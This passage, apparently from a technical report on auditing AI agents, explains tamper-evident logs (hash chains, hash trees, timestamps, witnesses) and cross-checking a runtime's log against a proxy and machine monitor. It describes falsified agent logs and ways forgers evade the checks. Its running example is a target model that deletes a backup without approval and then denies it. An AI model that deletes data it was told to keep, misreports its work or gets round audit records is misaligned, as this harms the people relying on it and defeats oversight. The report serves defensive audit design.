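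A chain also can't reveal that its last entries are missing. If somebody deletes entries 3 and 4, the remaining log ends in a47b and every hash in it is correct. The deletion takes no computation, and the newest entries are often the ones an intruder most wants to remove.

### Keys that change after every entry

An intruder can't rewrite old entries if doing so requires a secret that no longer exists on the machine. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) proposes a method that takes little computation and protects the entries written before an attacker takes over. The conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the steps.

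The recorder begins with a secret key, A(0), and shares it with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry, it computes a message authentication code over the chain's latest hash. It then hashes the key to get the next one:

t(n) = MAC(A(n), h(n))

A(n+1) = H(A(n))

The recorder stores the tag t(n) with the entry and erases A(n) immediately. The trusted machine can compute every key from A(0) and so check every tag. But nobody can feasibly run H backwards, so a person who has the current key can't work out earlier ones.

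Suppose an intruder takes over the recorder just after it has written entry 2107 and replaced the key A(2107) with A(2108). The intruder can write whatever entries they like from then on, but they can't produce a valid tag for an altered entry 2107 or any earlier one, so they can't rewrite the whole log. If they take over just before the recorder replaces A(2107), they can also alter entry 2107 and give it a valid tag.

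This also makes it harder to cut off the end of the log. An intruder who deletes entries 2105 to 2107 can't add new entries to the shortened log, because the next one needs the key A(2105), which is gone. They could still leave the log short. Schneier and Kelsey therefore have the recorder write a closing entry with the time and then erase its last key. An intruder can't forge that entry at an earlier point. The closing entry may also be missing because of a crash, so the firm would still have to find out what happened.

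The method was designed for a machine that contacts the trusted machine only occasionally. A recorder with a constant, reliable connection can send each entry away immediately.

Changing keys protect the firm against an intruder but do little for the engineer, who doubts the firm itself, because the firm could keep a copy of A(0) and recompute every key and tag. Giving A(0) to her own company wouldn't settle a dispute either, since both sides could then make tags.

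Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that several recorders store each other's latest hashes in their own logs. Anyone who wants to rewrite one log unnoticed then has to rewrite the others too. This would help the engineer if some of those recorders belonged to other organisations.

### Proving one entry with a hash tree

To check entry 2107 against a hash she saved, the engineer needs every later entry up to the one whose hash she saved, or at least a hash of each. If the chain covers the full text of entries, she needs that text, and many of the entries may concern other customers.

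A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this. The recorder hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one hash remains. With four entries, this last hash, the root, is

root = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d))

where a, b, c and d are the hashes of the entries. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the firm gives the engineer the entry, the hash a, and the combined hash of c and d. She computes b herself, joins it to a, hashes the pair, joins the result to the other half and hashes again. If she gets the root she saved earlier, entry 2 was in the log in exactly this form. She learns nothing of the other entries except two hashes.

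Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of n entries contains about log2(n) hashes. For a million entries, that is about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) adapts hash trees to logs that keep growing. Its proofs need up to twice as many hashes as those for a fixed tree, or up to 40 for a million entries, because they also cover the path to the newest entry. Proving that any one event is in a log of 80 million takes about 3 kilobytes, whereas a hash chain might require 800 megabytes. The prototype recorded 1,750 events per second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other hardware computed the signatures.

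The firm can also prove that a new root extends an old one. If the engineer saved the root on 19 August, she can ask in October for a short proof that the current log still contains every entry it had then, unchanged and in the same position. The firm can't supply this proof if it has rewritten that part of the log.

Crosby and Wallach also let each branch of the tree carry a summary of the entries below it. In their example, a bank records the largest transaction in each branch, so an auditor who asks for all transactions above a certain amount can verify that the list is complete. The testing firm could likewise record the highest severity in each branch. It could then skip branches whose highest severity is below 7 and still prove that it had left out no logged finding of 7 or above.

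A tree by itself doesn't prevent a full rewrite, because the firm can rebuild the tree as easily as a chain. Crosby and Wallach stress that somebody has to save the roots and demand proofs. If the firm knows nobody will ever check a root, it can change everything under that root. The people who save roots also need to compare them, or the firm could show one log to the engineer and another to an arbitrator.

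### What a timestamp proves

The recorder can stamp an entry with any time, so a doubtful reader needs an outside source for the time. This is usually a time-stamping authority, which signs a hash together with the current time. *RFC 3161 Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001) gives the standard procedure and explains that the resulting token supports the claim that the data existed before a particular time. An organisation may run an authority for its own use, but a token from the testing firm's own authority wouldn't persuade the engineer.

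A token therefore sets the latest time a record could have been written, but not the earliest. If the firm got a token for h(2107) at 14:05 on 19 August, it can't have invented the finding in October, but it could have written it days before getting the token.

To show that an entry was made after a given time, the recorder must make its hash depend on something nobody could have known before that time. A chain does this easily. Suppose the recorder gets a token at 14:00, stores it as entry 2101 and continues the chain. h(2107) then depends on the authority's signature, which nobody could have predicted, so it must have been computed after 14:00. The token from 14:05 sets the latest time, so the finding must have entered the chain within those five minutes.

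| Evidence about the finding | What it proves |
|---|---|
| The recorder's clock | Nothing, to a reader who doubts the firm |
| Its place in an intact chain | It entered the chain after the entry before it |
| An outside token for its hash | It existed by the time in the token |
| An outside token stored earlier in the chain | It entered the chain after the time in that token |

The earliest time limits when the hash could have been made, not when the words were written, so somebody could have typed the finding at noon and filed it at 14:02. Neither bound shows when the target deleted the backup.

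A timestamping service that colluded with the firm could sign a false time. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes procedures meant to make it infeasible to backdate or postdate a document, even with the service's help. In one, the service chains together the hashes of all its customers' documents. To give a document an August date in October, the service would have to replace every timestamp it had issued since that date, including those that other customers already hold.

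A service could still cause confusion by rewriting its whole chain, so it helps to publish the latest hash somewhere that is hard to change. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) reports that the company Surety has used this method since 1995, and shows Haber in 2018 with a copy of the New York Times containing the current hash. Every document covered by that hash must have existed by the newspaper's date, and nobody can alter all the printed copies. Haber and Stornetta note in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* that the method still depends on certain hashes remaining reliably available.

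Even an honest authority can't tell the engineer whether she has the right log. On 19 August the firm could have made two versions, one with a severity of 3 and one with 7, and obtained a token for each. Both tokens would be genuine, and the firm could have waited until October to decide which version to show her.

### Leaving the length and latest hash with a witness

A witness, a party outside the operator's control, prevents this by accepting only one history for each log. It regularly stores the log's length and latest hash, which would be 4 and e83f in the example with four entries.

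If somebody then deletes entry 4, the log has fewer entries than the witness recorded. If somebody rewrites the log from entry 2 onwards, the fourth hash is 3b58 instead of e83f. When the log has grown to nine entries, the checker compares the fourth hash with the witness's old value and the ninth with its new one. The witness never needs to see an entry, and two short values are enough for a log of any size.

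A company using Halo-record can delete a day's entries and recompute the hash chain. According to Help Net Security, anyone can run the package's check without a key or an account, but a recomputed chain would pass it. Halo-record therefore relies on a witness, which can expose the deletion if it stored the number of records and the latest hash at the end of that day.

A company can run the witness itself, which helps it detect tampering by its own staff or an intruder but proves nothing to a customer. Kuan, the package's author, plans to fund his work with a hosted witness service. A customer who relies on such a service should get the stored values directly from the service, not through the company whose log is being checked.

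The witness covers only records that existed when it last stored the values. If it stores them on the hour, somebody at the firm could alter the 14:02 finding at 14:40 and recompute the chain from there. The witness would accept the new version at 15:00 because it never had the old one. Shorter intervals narrow this gap. Keys that change over time also help, since an intruder who arrives at 14:40 can't produce a valid tag for 14:02, though the firm could if it had kept the first key.

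### Agent Flight Recorder

Two organisations in a dispute may not agree on a witness. Bindschaedler and colleagues address this with a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers store and extend together. Their Agent Flight Recorder records each action with the model's request, the policy checks, any human approval, what the runtime executed and what changed. It also records the sources the agent had read, the software versions and, where one agent delegated the task to another, which agent asked which.

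The recorder chains these entries and builds a hash tree over every 100 of them. It then links the root of each tree, M(t), to the previous batch:

R(t) = H(M(t) ‖ R(t−1))

It sends the blockchain only the 32-byte R(t) and a reference to the previous batch. The entries stay with the operator. A reader who has an entry and its proof can compute R(t) and compare it with the public value.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, including the last two. The table gives the share of changes that each version of the system detected. A fork is a second version of the log that matches the first up to some point and then differs.

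| Change | Chain only | Chain and trees | Chain, trees and blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapped entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain failed to detect changes at one position in ten, the last entry. Each entry in the chain stores the hash of the previous one, so no entry stores the hash of the last. The hash trees detected changes there too, because the recorder had already stored the last entry's hash when it completed the batch.

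The 90% and 100% figures apply to an editor who changes an entry without recomputing the later hashes. The fork test comes closest to the case of an editor who does recompute them. In that test, the chain and the trees detected nothing because both versions were internally consistent, and only the comparison with the blockchain revealed the difference. The system raised no false alarms, but each detection rate comes from a single run on artificial data. Bindschaedler and colleagues also note that an operator needs copies on another machine to detect whether entries were removed from the end of the log after a break-in.

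Recording an entry took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain JSON log. The slowest 1% of entries took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder prepares and signs a blockchain transaction at the end of each batch, which it could do in the background. A replay of 38 events from real SWE-agent runs showed the same pattern with shorter times.

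The blockchain's cost depends on how often the recorder uses it. The next table gives the cost for 100,000 entries on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and on a cheaper network built on top of it. It also shows how long a new entry can stay unprotected if the agent produces one entry per second.

| Entries per batch | Longest unprotected time | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on the cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
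| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work on a test network and calculated the dollar amounts from assumed prices, so the real cost could differ a lot. An operator could also delay a batch while altering its entries, so someone has to check that batches arrive regularly.

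They argue that a blockchain is the only one of five options that two parties can use without agreeing on it beforehand. This is true of the ledger, but the engineer would still need to know which account on it belongs to the firm's recorder. She would also need the entries and proofs from the firm, because the blockchain stores only hashes.

For many audits, a cheaper method would be enough. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal use, and think a time-stamping authority or a public log of hashes may be better when both sides have already chosen an auditor. The testing firm and the developer could name a witness in the contract they sign before the tests. The study did not measure any of these alternatives.

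Separate fields also made the entries easier to search. In an artificial incident, a text search for policy checks returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a search by field returned only that one. Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote both the incident and the searches, and they caution against generalising from the result.

### Erasing personal data from a chained log

A chain makes deletion visible, which is a problem when the firm has to delete something. Suppose the finding quotes a message with an employee's phone number, and the employee asks the firm to erase it. If the chain covers the full text, erasing the number breaks every hash from that entry on.

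The recorder can avoid this by storing the content separately, in encrypted form, and including only its hash in the chain:

h(n) = H(h(n−1) ‖ provenance ‖ H(content))

The firm can then remove the content, leave H(content) in place and still verify the chain. Kodathala's gateway does this under the name crypto-erasure. It clears the encrypted content of entries older than the retention period, marks them as redacted and adds an entry about the redaction. Every row remains, so a reader can still verify that a decision took place and what it was.

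Clearing the content leaves any copies in backups readable to whoever has the key. Destroying the key makes all the copies unreadable at once, provided nobody has kept a copy of it. For this to work, the firm has to be able to destroy the key for one entry without making the other entries unreadable.

Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each entry with its own key, so an operator can give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand. The recorder computes these keys from a batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that deleting an entry's key is therefore ineffective while the batch key exists, and they recommend destroying or replacing the batch key. But the recorder computes the batch key from a master secret, so it could recreate that key too. A firm that expects erasure requests would do better to generate a random key for each entry or each person.

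The remaining hash can also reveal short content. If the content were only a phone number, someone could hash every possible number until one matched. The recorder can prevent this by adding a long random value to the content before hashing it, and destroying that value together with the key. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme avoids the problem by computing its hash chain over the encrypted content.

Names in the provenance fields are harder to erase, since the chain covers them directly. The recorder can use staff numbers in those fields and store the list of names separately. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether destroying a key counts as erasure under European data protection law. Destroying the key does weaken the record as evidence, because the firm could afterwards prove that the auditor filed a finding at 14:02, but not what the finding was.

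### Write-once storage

Hash chains, hash trees and outside witnesses can show that an entry is missing, but they can't restore it. According to Kuan, investigators could retrieve only some of the attacking agent's logs after the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A witness's hash would not have restored the rest.

Schneier and Kelsey note that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion. Preventing it requires a medium that nobody can overwrite, and they give a writable CD, a write-once disk and a paper printout as examples. The astronomer Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this reason. Cloud storage can imitate such a medium by blocking changes to a file, or its deletion, before a set date, and Kodathala suggests keeping the chain's latest hash in such a store.

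Crosby and Wallach's tree suits write-once storage, because a finished branch never changes and the recorder can write each part once, in order. In the slides for their paper, Crosby and Wallach warn that write-once appliances are secure only if they work correctly. The firm can guard against a faulty or compromised appliance by chaining the entries on it and giving the latest hash to a witness.

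Write-once storage also makes personal data hard to remove. The firm can encrypt the data it puts there and keep the keys on ordinary storage, where it can still destroy them to make the data unreadable.

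## What a sealed log cannot show, and how a second record finds it

Hash chains, signatures, witnesses and write-once storage protect an entry only after the recorder has written it. If the testing firm's runtime leaves out the two branches in which the target refused to delete the backup, the recorder still computes a valid chain over the remaining entries, and the witness stores a matching length and latest hash. Every check the engineer runs will pass, just as it would if the log were complete.

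Dai and colleagues showed this in the test where aider's hash chain passed verification on all 28 false records. They had added a sentence to 14 of the records saying that the agent re-ran the failing test and the whole suite after its change, and that every test passed.

The tool calls missing from SWE-agent's records disappeared without any interference. In the 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%) never reached the saved record. In 21 cases, the model had sent several calls in one reply. Another 14 calls had a timeout setting that SWE-agent rejects, and the last two remain unexplained. SWE-agent reported the rejections to the model, so the model had information that a later reader of the record lacks.

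Dai and colleagues examined 365 unaltered records from five runtimes and found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent. Most records were sound, but a reader with only one record can't tell whether it is one of the 33. Most current software wouldn't give that reader anything else to consult, since none of the sixteen frameworks in the study kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the runtime. Two people re-judged 33 of the study's other verdicts on these frameworks and agreed with 26, but they did not re-judge this finding.

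### Two histories with the same log

Stronger cryptography would not solve this. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no seal on a party's own log can establish that the log is complete. The proof concerns claims that every action of some kind met a stated policy. Before anyone reads a record, the claim has to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. There are three possible verdicts:

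- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action within the claim broke the policy.
- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records captured every such action, and each one met the policy.
- **Undecidable:** neither of these holds, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

A sealed log alone cannot show that an employee approved every deletion the target made in a session. In history A, the target deletes two files with approval, and the log records both deletions. In history B, it also deletes the March backup without approval, and the runtime does not record that deletion. The log is the same in both histories, and so are its hashes, its signatures and the values a witness holds.

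Let R(A) and R(B) be everything the auditor can read in each history, and V the rule that turns records into a verdict. Then

R(A) = R(B), so V(R(A)) = V(R(B))

Because "supported" would be wrong in history B and "contradicted" would be wrong in history A, a rule that never gives a wrong verdict must return "undecidable". The same argument applies to any session in which an unapproved deletion could happen without changing any record outside the audited party's control. However clean the log of such a session looks, a history like B could have produced it, so the auditor can never return "supported".

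If the storage service keeps its own list of deletions, the auditor can tell the two histories apart because the list differs between them. Zhao assumes that such an outside writer records accurately and that the audited party can't alter the writer's records.

Zhao also assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. The proof doesn't need this assumption, since an omission is enough to create history B, but the assumption matters for "contradicted" verdicts. The testing firm writes a log about another company's model, and the engineer may well suspect that the firm invented a violation. To persuade her, the firm would need an outside record of the deletion.

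### What readers notice

A careful reader might still notice that something is wrong with a log. Dai and colleagues tested this with fourteen programming tasks, eight based on real production failures and six from a public benchmark. Five runtimes, all using Claude Sonnet 5, attempted each task twice, with a limit of seven minutes per attempt. Three models then read the 140 logs, along with the output of the failing test before the run and the final code changes. Each model had to name the fault in the code and quote the passages it relied on.

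A program traced each quotation to its author and counted it as corroborated if the passage came from a source other than the agent. This standard is lenient because it counts tool output that the runtime had filed. The readers also labelled their own quotations, so the researchers could compare those labels with the program's.

The researchers also made copies of 115 logs and removed, changed or added one item in each copy. They asked readers whether a log had been altered, without showing the original and the copy together. Human volunteers did parts of the same work, judging all 115 pairs but only samples of the rest.

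| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | DeepSeek V4 Pro | People, by majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named the fault | 91% | 74% | 81% | 11 of 14 |
| Quotations corroborated, by the program's count | 69% | 41% | 48% | Not measured |
| Quotations corroborated, by the reader's own labels | 87% | 96% | 94% | Not measured |
| Called an altered log altered | 49% | 85% | 49% | 37% |
| Called an unaltered log altered | 5% | 42% | 20% | 10% |

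With only the final code, the models named the fault in at most 17% of runs, so the logs were clearly useful. But every model overrated its evidence, by 18 to 55 percentage points. Before a later set of runs with GPT-5.5, the researchers predicted a gap of at least 10 points for Sonnet, and it was 30. Some quotations did not appear in the material, including 15% of DeepSeek's. People who checked 100 of the program's labels agreed with 82.

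Among the models with a tolerable false-alarm rate, Sonnet detected the most altered logs, about half. Gemini detected more but flagged two in five unaltered logs. Even Sonnet's 5% false-alarm rate would cause trouble in practice. If one log in a hundred had been altered, Sonnet would raise about 5 correct warnings and 51 false ones per 1,000 logs, so roughly one warning in twelve would be right.

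The researchers made the alterations fairly carefully, refining them over five rounds until another copy of Sonnet, shown both versions side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time. DeepSeek picked it 61% of the time in the same test. Cruder changes would probably be easier to notice.

Sonnet and DeepSeek had particular trouble detecting omissions. When asked whether aider's records were faithful, Sonnet rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 honest ones. Both were better at detecting the invented sentence about passing tests, which Sonnet flagged in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11. However, when asked only what had happened in the run, Sonnet quoted that sentence as the agent's own report every time.

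### Comparing two records in both directions

An auditor who has a second record can compare the accounts mechanically, without relying on a reader's judgement. Dai and colleagues place the second writer at two points that an agent's runtime can't avoid, because it has to call the model and it has to act on the machine. Their method works as follows:

1. A proxy, a program that forwards messages, sits between the runtime and the model and stores every request and reply. This captures the model's text, its tool calls and the tool results the runtime passes back.
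2. A monitor outside the runtime logs every process that starts, every file that changes and the exit code of each process. An exit code is a number a program returns when it finishes, with zero normally meaning success.
3. Another program copies the runtime's log while the runtime is writing it, so that later edits show up against the copy.
4. After the run, a short set of rules splits the log into units, each of which is one piece of model text, one tool call's arguments or one tool output.
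5. A program looks for each unit of the second record in the log, then for each unit of the log in the second record.

The second record has its own hash chain, and a public time-stamping service signs its latest hash.

In the example with real tools, suppose somebody makes the runtime write a false log so that the target's session looks harmless. The comparison covers five events.

| Event | Runtime's log | Second record | Result |
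|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The target asks for a list of the backup folder | Same | Match |
| 2 | The tool returns a list that includes the March backup | Same | Match |
| 3 | No entry | The target asks a tool to delete the March backup | Omission |
| 4 | The tool returns "0 files deleted" | The tool returns "1 file deleted" | Rewrite |
| 5 | The target writes that the backup is still in place | No entry | Fabrication |

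Each account has four items, so comparing their lengths would not show that they differ. The second record contains the deletion request in event 3 and "1 file deleted", neither of which has a match in the log. The log contains "0 files deleted" and the target's statement in event 5, neither of which has a match in the second record. A rewritten item can therefore appear in both lists of unmatched items, in its true form in one and its false form in the other.

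Matching must allow for differences in spacing and in how each format encodes special characters. Each unit must also match within a single row of the second record, or a false entry assembled from pieces of several genuine messages could pass.

The comparison also needs exemptions, because a runtime legitimately logs some text that never goes to the model. For example, when a run ends, the runtime may log the last tool output without sending it to the model. Without an exemption, the search from the log to the second record would flag that output as a fabrication. Dai and colleagues base these exemptions on an item's place in the log's structure. If the exemptions were based on wording, a forger could exploit them by including the exempt words.

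### How well the comparison worked

The two searches found all 28 falsehoods that the hash chain had missed in aider's records, and flagged none of 28 honest ones. Dai and colleagues then ran the comparison on logs with one alteration each.

| Logs | Alterations found | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged as containing extra or changed items |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 runs, used to develop the rules | 98 of 115 | Not measured, because the program could use the original |
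| DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, new to the rules | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the first exemptions, 1 with all of them |
| GPT-5.5 runs on three runtimes, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs on two more runtimes, with the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

In the DeepSeek runs, the comparison found 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 rewrites and 38 of 43 fabrications. It also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs when it used only the exemptions the researchers had listed in advance. Most of these false alarms came from the last tool output of a run. The researchers had exempted that output for one log format and later extended the exemption to two more. With all the exemptions applied, only one false alarm remained. This is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because anyone can remove false alarms by writing exemptions after seeing them.

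The GPT-5.5 runs are a fairer test because the researchers fixed the rules and exemptions and committed them to their code repository before the first run. The comparison found 29 of 30 omissions, 16 of 17 rewrites and all 19 fabrications, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. Even if those logs were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3.5%, and they are not fully independent because they cover only fourteen tasks.

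Rules that never reported anything would also produce no false alarms. To rule this out, the researchers compared 199 unaltered logs from the DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 runs with the second record of a different task, and the rules flagged all 199.

The search for omissions reported items in 15 of the 84 unaltered logs, and these were tool calls that SWE-agent had actually lost. It missed others, since 19 of SWE-agent's logs lacked at least one call. In the later runs, it also flagged 6 unaltered logs from cline, another coding agent, which had shortened long files in its log. The model had received more text than these logs contained, although nobody had tampered with them. An auditor would have to check such cases by hand.

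Someone who knows the rules can look for gaps in them. Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the second record, and asked it to add one fabrication to each of 100 logs over two rounds. The program caught all 65 fabrications that used new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine message, because it checked only that the message existed somewhere in the second record. A stricter version lets each genuine message account for only one log entry, with an exception for tool outputs. It caught all 50 fabrications in the second round but also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered cline logs.

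The comparison program and the recorders take about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each log format. Over 300 timed calls, the proxy added a median of about 1.2 milliseconds on the host machine and about 0.5 milliseconds inside the isolated network that the GPT-5.5 runs used. In those runs, which covered three runtimes, the second record needed 1.08 times the storage of the logs it checked. The prototype used 2.78 times their storage because two of the runtimes rewrite their whole log at every step and the recorder kept each version.

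### False tool output and events outside both records

A proxy can't reveal false information in the log if the runtime also sends that information to the model. To test this, Dai and colleagues modified mini-SWE-agent, a smaller relative of SWE-agent, so that it changed a failed test result to a pass before sending the result to the model or writing it to the log. The proxy's record contained the same false result as the log.

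The monitor on the machine had recorded the test program's exit code, which still showed a failure. A rule that compared exit codes with logged results flagged a mismatch in all 11 runs where the modified runtime hid a failure, and in none of the 14 normal runs. In three other runs, the modified runtime had no failure to hide.

The agent fixed the code anyway in 12 of the 14 modified runs, which the researchers had not expected. In the other two, Sonnet correctly concluded from the log alone that the fault remained, but when it was also given the second record, it concluded both times that the agent had fixed the fault. More material can therefore mislead a reader if it repeats the same false text. In the ordinary runs with Sonnet as the agent, adding the second record changed how often readers named the fault by at most 2 percentage points. The researchers did not ask readers who had both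 records to look for alterations.

Several things remain invisible to the comparison, or nearly so:

- **The final tool output.** It never goes back to the model, so the monitor has only its exit code. The one rewrite missed in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs was of this kind.
- **Prompts in the log.** The rules do not check text that the log attributes to the user, so a false instruction there would pass.
- **Copies kept for display.** In two logs from the opencode agent, the comparison missed a changed word in a field that stores a file's text for the user's screen. The version sent to the model was intact.
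- **Activity on other machines.** The monitor covers one machine, so it can't confirm that the storage service really deleted the backup.
- **Truth.** If the target denied the deletion, the proxy can show that it wrote the denial, not that the denial was true.

The firm can reduce the gap for remote activity by adding records from the services involved, such as a receipt signed by the storage service. The study covered only five runtimes, one operator and short programming tasks. An agent that works for days or moves between machines would give the second writer much more to record.

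### An email case with three writers

Zhao works through a case in which three parties each hold part of the evidence. A firm's agent summarises documents and emails them, and the firm says that "a person approves every external email". Zhao rewrites this as a checkable claim: for every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026, a signed-in person had already approved a grant that covered it. A grant is a recorded permission, and under this policy it must name the recipient and the attachment's hash.

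The agent writes its own log. An authorization server records the permissions it grants. A mail gateway records each delivery and computes the attachment's hash itself. Different teams run the server and the gateway, and the agent can't write to either record.

| Email | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | The agent's log names a grant, the server shows that a person approved it 3 seconds before the agent's log entry, and the gateway delivered the same attachment to the same recipient | Met the policy |
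| tx-23 | The agent's log shows that a user confirmed in the chat window, the gateway delivered the email, and the server's complete log has no matching grant | Broke the policy |
| tx-31 | The agent's log names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | The gateway shows it leaving the agent's account, but the agent's signed log has no entry and the server has no grant | Undecidable |

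The email tx-23 alone contradicts the March claim. The firm would need to match every March delivery to a grant before it could call the claim supported, so a single approved email such as tx-19 is not enough.

The confirmation for tx-23 does not count as approval because the agent's own interface wrote it. It shows that the interface logged a click under a user's account. The person may well have meant to send the email, but the policy requires a grant, and the server has none.

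The missing grant for tx-31 is different, because the server's log for the relevant hour no longer exists. The person may have approved the email, so Zhao would consider it a mistake to find a violation and would report the lost log separately. A missing entry is evidence only if the record that should contain it is complete for the relevant period.

The agent's log has a valid signature and hash chain but no entry for the fourth email, which the gateway recorded. A seal cannot show whether an entry is missing. Zhao does not blame the agent, since a person could have sent the email from the same account. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each email, Zhao could have checked whether the agent sent this one. A second record therefore needs reliable provenance fields as much as the first does.

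Zhao made up these records for teaching and did not test the method on a running agent. One way to test it would be to plant known violations, then delete fields or whole records and count how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### Whether the second writer can be trusted

The second writer could also lie or make mistakes, so comparing the two accounts can show that they disagree but not which one is right. If the testing firm runs both recorders, it could falsify both.

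A second record still makes undetected errors less likely, as long as the writers fail independently. If each writer misses 1 event in 100 and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same event about once in 10,000. But if there is a 1 in 50 chance that the firm would falsify both records, the risk can't fall below 1 in 50, however good the writers are. The engineer therefore needs to know who could change both records.

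Dai and colleagues first deal with a dishonest runtime. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the runtime and the monitor had separate database accounts, so the runtime could not write entries in the monitor's name. The runtime could reach the outside world only through the proxy, and it made no connection by another route in any of the 84 runs. These measures protect the second record from the runtime, but not from the operator who set it up.

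The model's provider may store its own copy of each call, which gives some protection against a dishonest operator. The researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls in those runs, and all were identical to the proxy's. In the later runs on two more runtimes, the provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls and 234 of 316, though these also matched. The provider's copies cover only traffic with the model, so they wouldn't expose a false test result that the runtime had sent to the model. They are also weaker evidence if the provider is a party to the dispute.

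The idea of having each party keep its own account is older than language models. *PeerReview: Practical accountability for distributed systems* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for networks in which each administrator can observe only their own machines and may be competing with the others.

In PeerReview, every machine keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives. Before sending a message, a machine logs it and attaches a signed hash of its log up to that entry. The receiver logs the message with this signature and replies with a signed hash of its own log. Neither machine can then safely drop its entry, because the other holds signed proof of it. The receiver also can't invent a message, since it would need the sender's signature.

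PeerReview assigns each machine a small group of other machines, called witnesses, to check its log. The witnesses fetch the log, feed the recorded inputs into a reference copy of the machine's software and compare the outputs with those in the log. This works only if the software always gives the same output for the same input. With an agent, the witnesses would have to treat the model's replies as recorded inputs and replay only the runtime.

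PeerReview requires at least one honest party among a machine and its checkers, but no particular checker has to be honest. If a tenth of all machines were faulty and three checkers were chosen at random, all three would be faulty one time in a thousand. That calculation would not hold if the testing firm chose three checkers that it controlled.

PeerReview also has limits that apply to agents. Haeberlen and colleagues note that two dishonest machines can hide the messages they exchange, as long as nothing an honest machine receives reveals them. PeerReview also can't check whether a machine reports the outside world correctly. In their example, a faulty weather station reports a light breeze as a gale, and only another station or a satellite image could expose the error.

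A machine that stops answering may be dishonest or have a bad connection, so PeerReview marks it as suspected until it replies. The design assumes that messages between honest machines eventually arrive if the sender repeats them often enough. Xiao and Xiao (2012), in *PeerReview re-evaluation for accountability in distributed systems or networks*, object that message loss is common on the internet.

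The testing firm would need to name a second writer before the tests begin. Zhao recommends naming one for each kind of consequential action and comparing the records routinely. The storage service could record deletions, and the model's provider could record the conversation. Zhao also advises keeping only the fields needed to decide the claim, because a full second copy of a session would duplicate its personal data.

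## Records that one model writes about another

A second record could confirm that the target wrote message 17, but calling the message a denial is the auditor's judgement, and the engineer may read it differently. The firm can narrow the dispute by keeping the runtime's log, the target's messages and the auditor's conclusions separate.

| Part of the record | In the example | Who supplies it | How to check it |
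|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The target called the delete tool in message 14, and the result was "1 file deleted" | The runtime | Compare it with a second record |
| Quotation | "I have not deleted any backups." | The target, in words the runtime copies | Compare it with the transcript |
| Judgement | The target broke an instruction and then denied it | The auditor | Read the messages |

The observation should include who produced the tool's result, because in a test with invented tools the auditor itself wrote "1 file deleted". The finding may still be fair, because the target could not tell that the result was invented, but the engineer needs to know that it was.

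Separating the parts also shows that the auditor should have cited another message in the original entry. The entry cites messages 14 and 17, but the judgement also depends on the employee's instruction to keep the backup, in, say, message 3.

### What Inspect stores

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) makes Inspect, an open-source framework for testing AI models. Inspect writes a log for every evaluation, with one part about the whole run and one part for each sample (one attempt at one test case). The fields in the table come from UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*.

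| Field | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|
| Evaluation and run identifiers, creation time | Inspect |
| Main model, and the model assigned to each role | The operator's settings, which Inspect copies |
| Package versions, code version, and whether the code had unsaved changes | The machine that runs Inspect |
| Each sample's unique identifier, start time and end time | Inspect |
| Messages | The models, tools and test designer |
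| Scores | A scoring program, which may call a model |
| Author and reason for a later edit | Whoever makes the edit |

Inspect already fills most provenance fields from its own state. It also records when a different model took over during a sample, and any settings changed during the run. An auditor and a target can each have a role, so one log can name both models.

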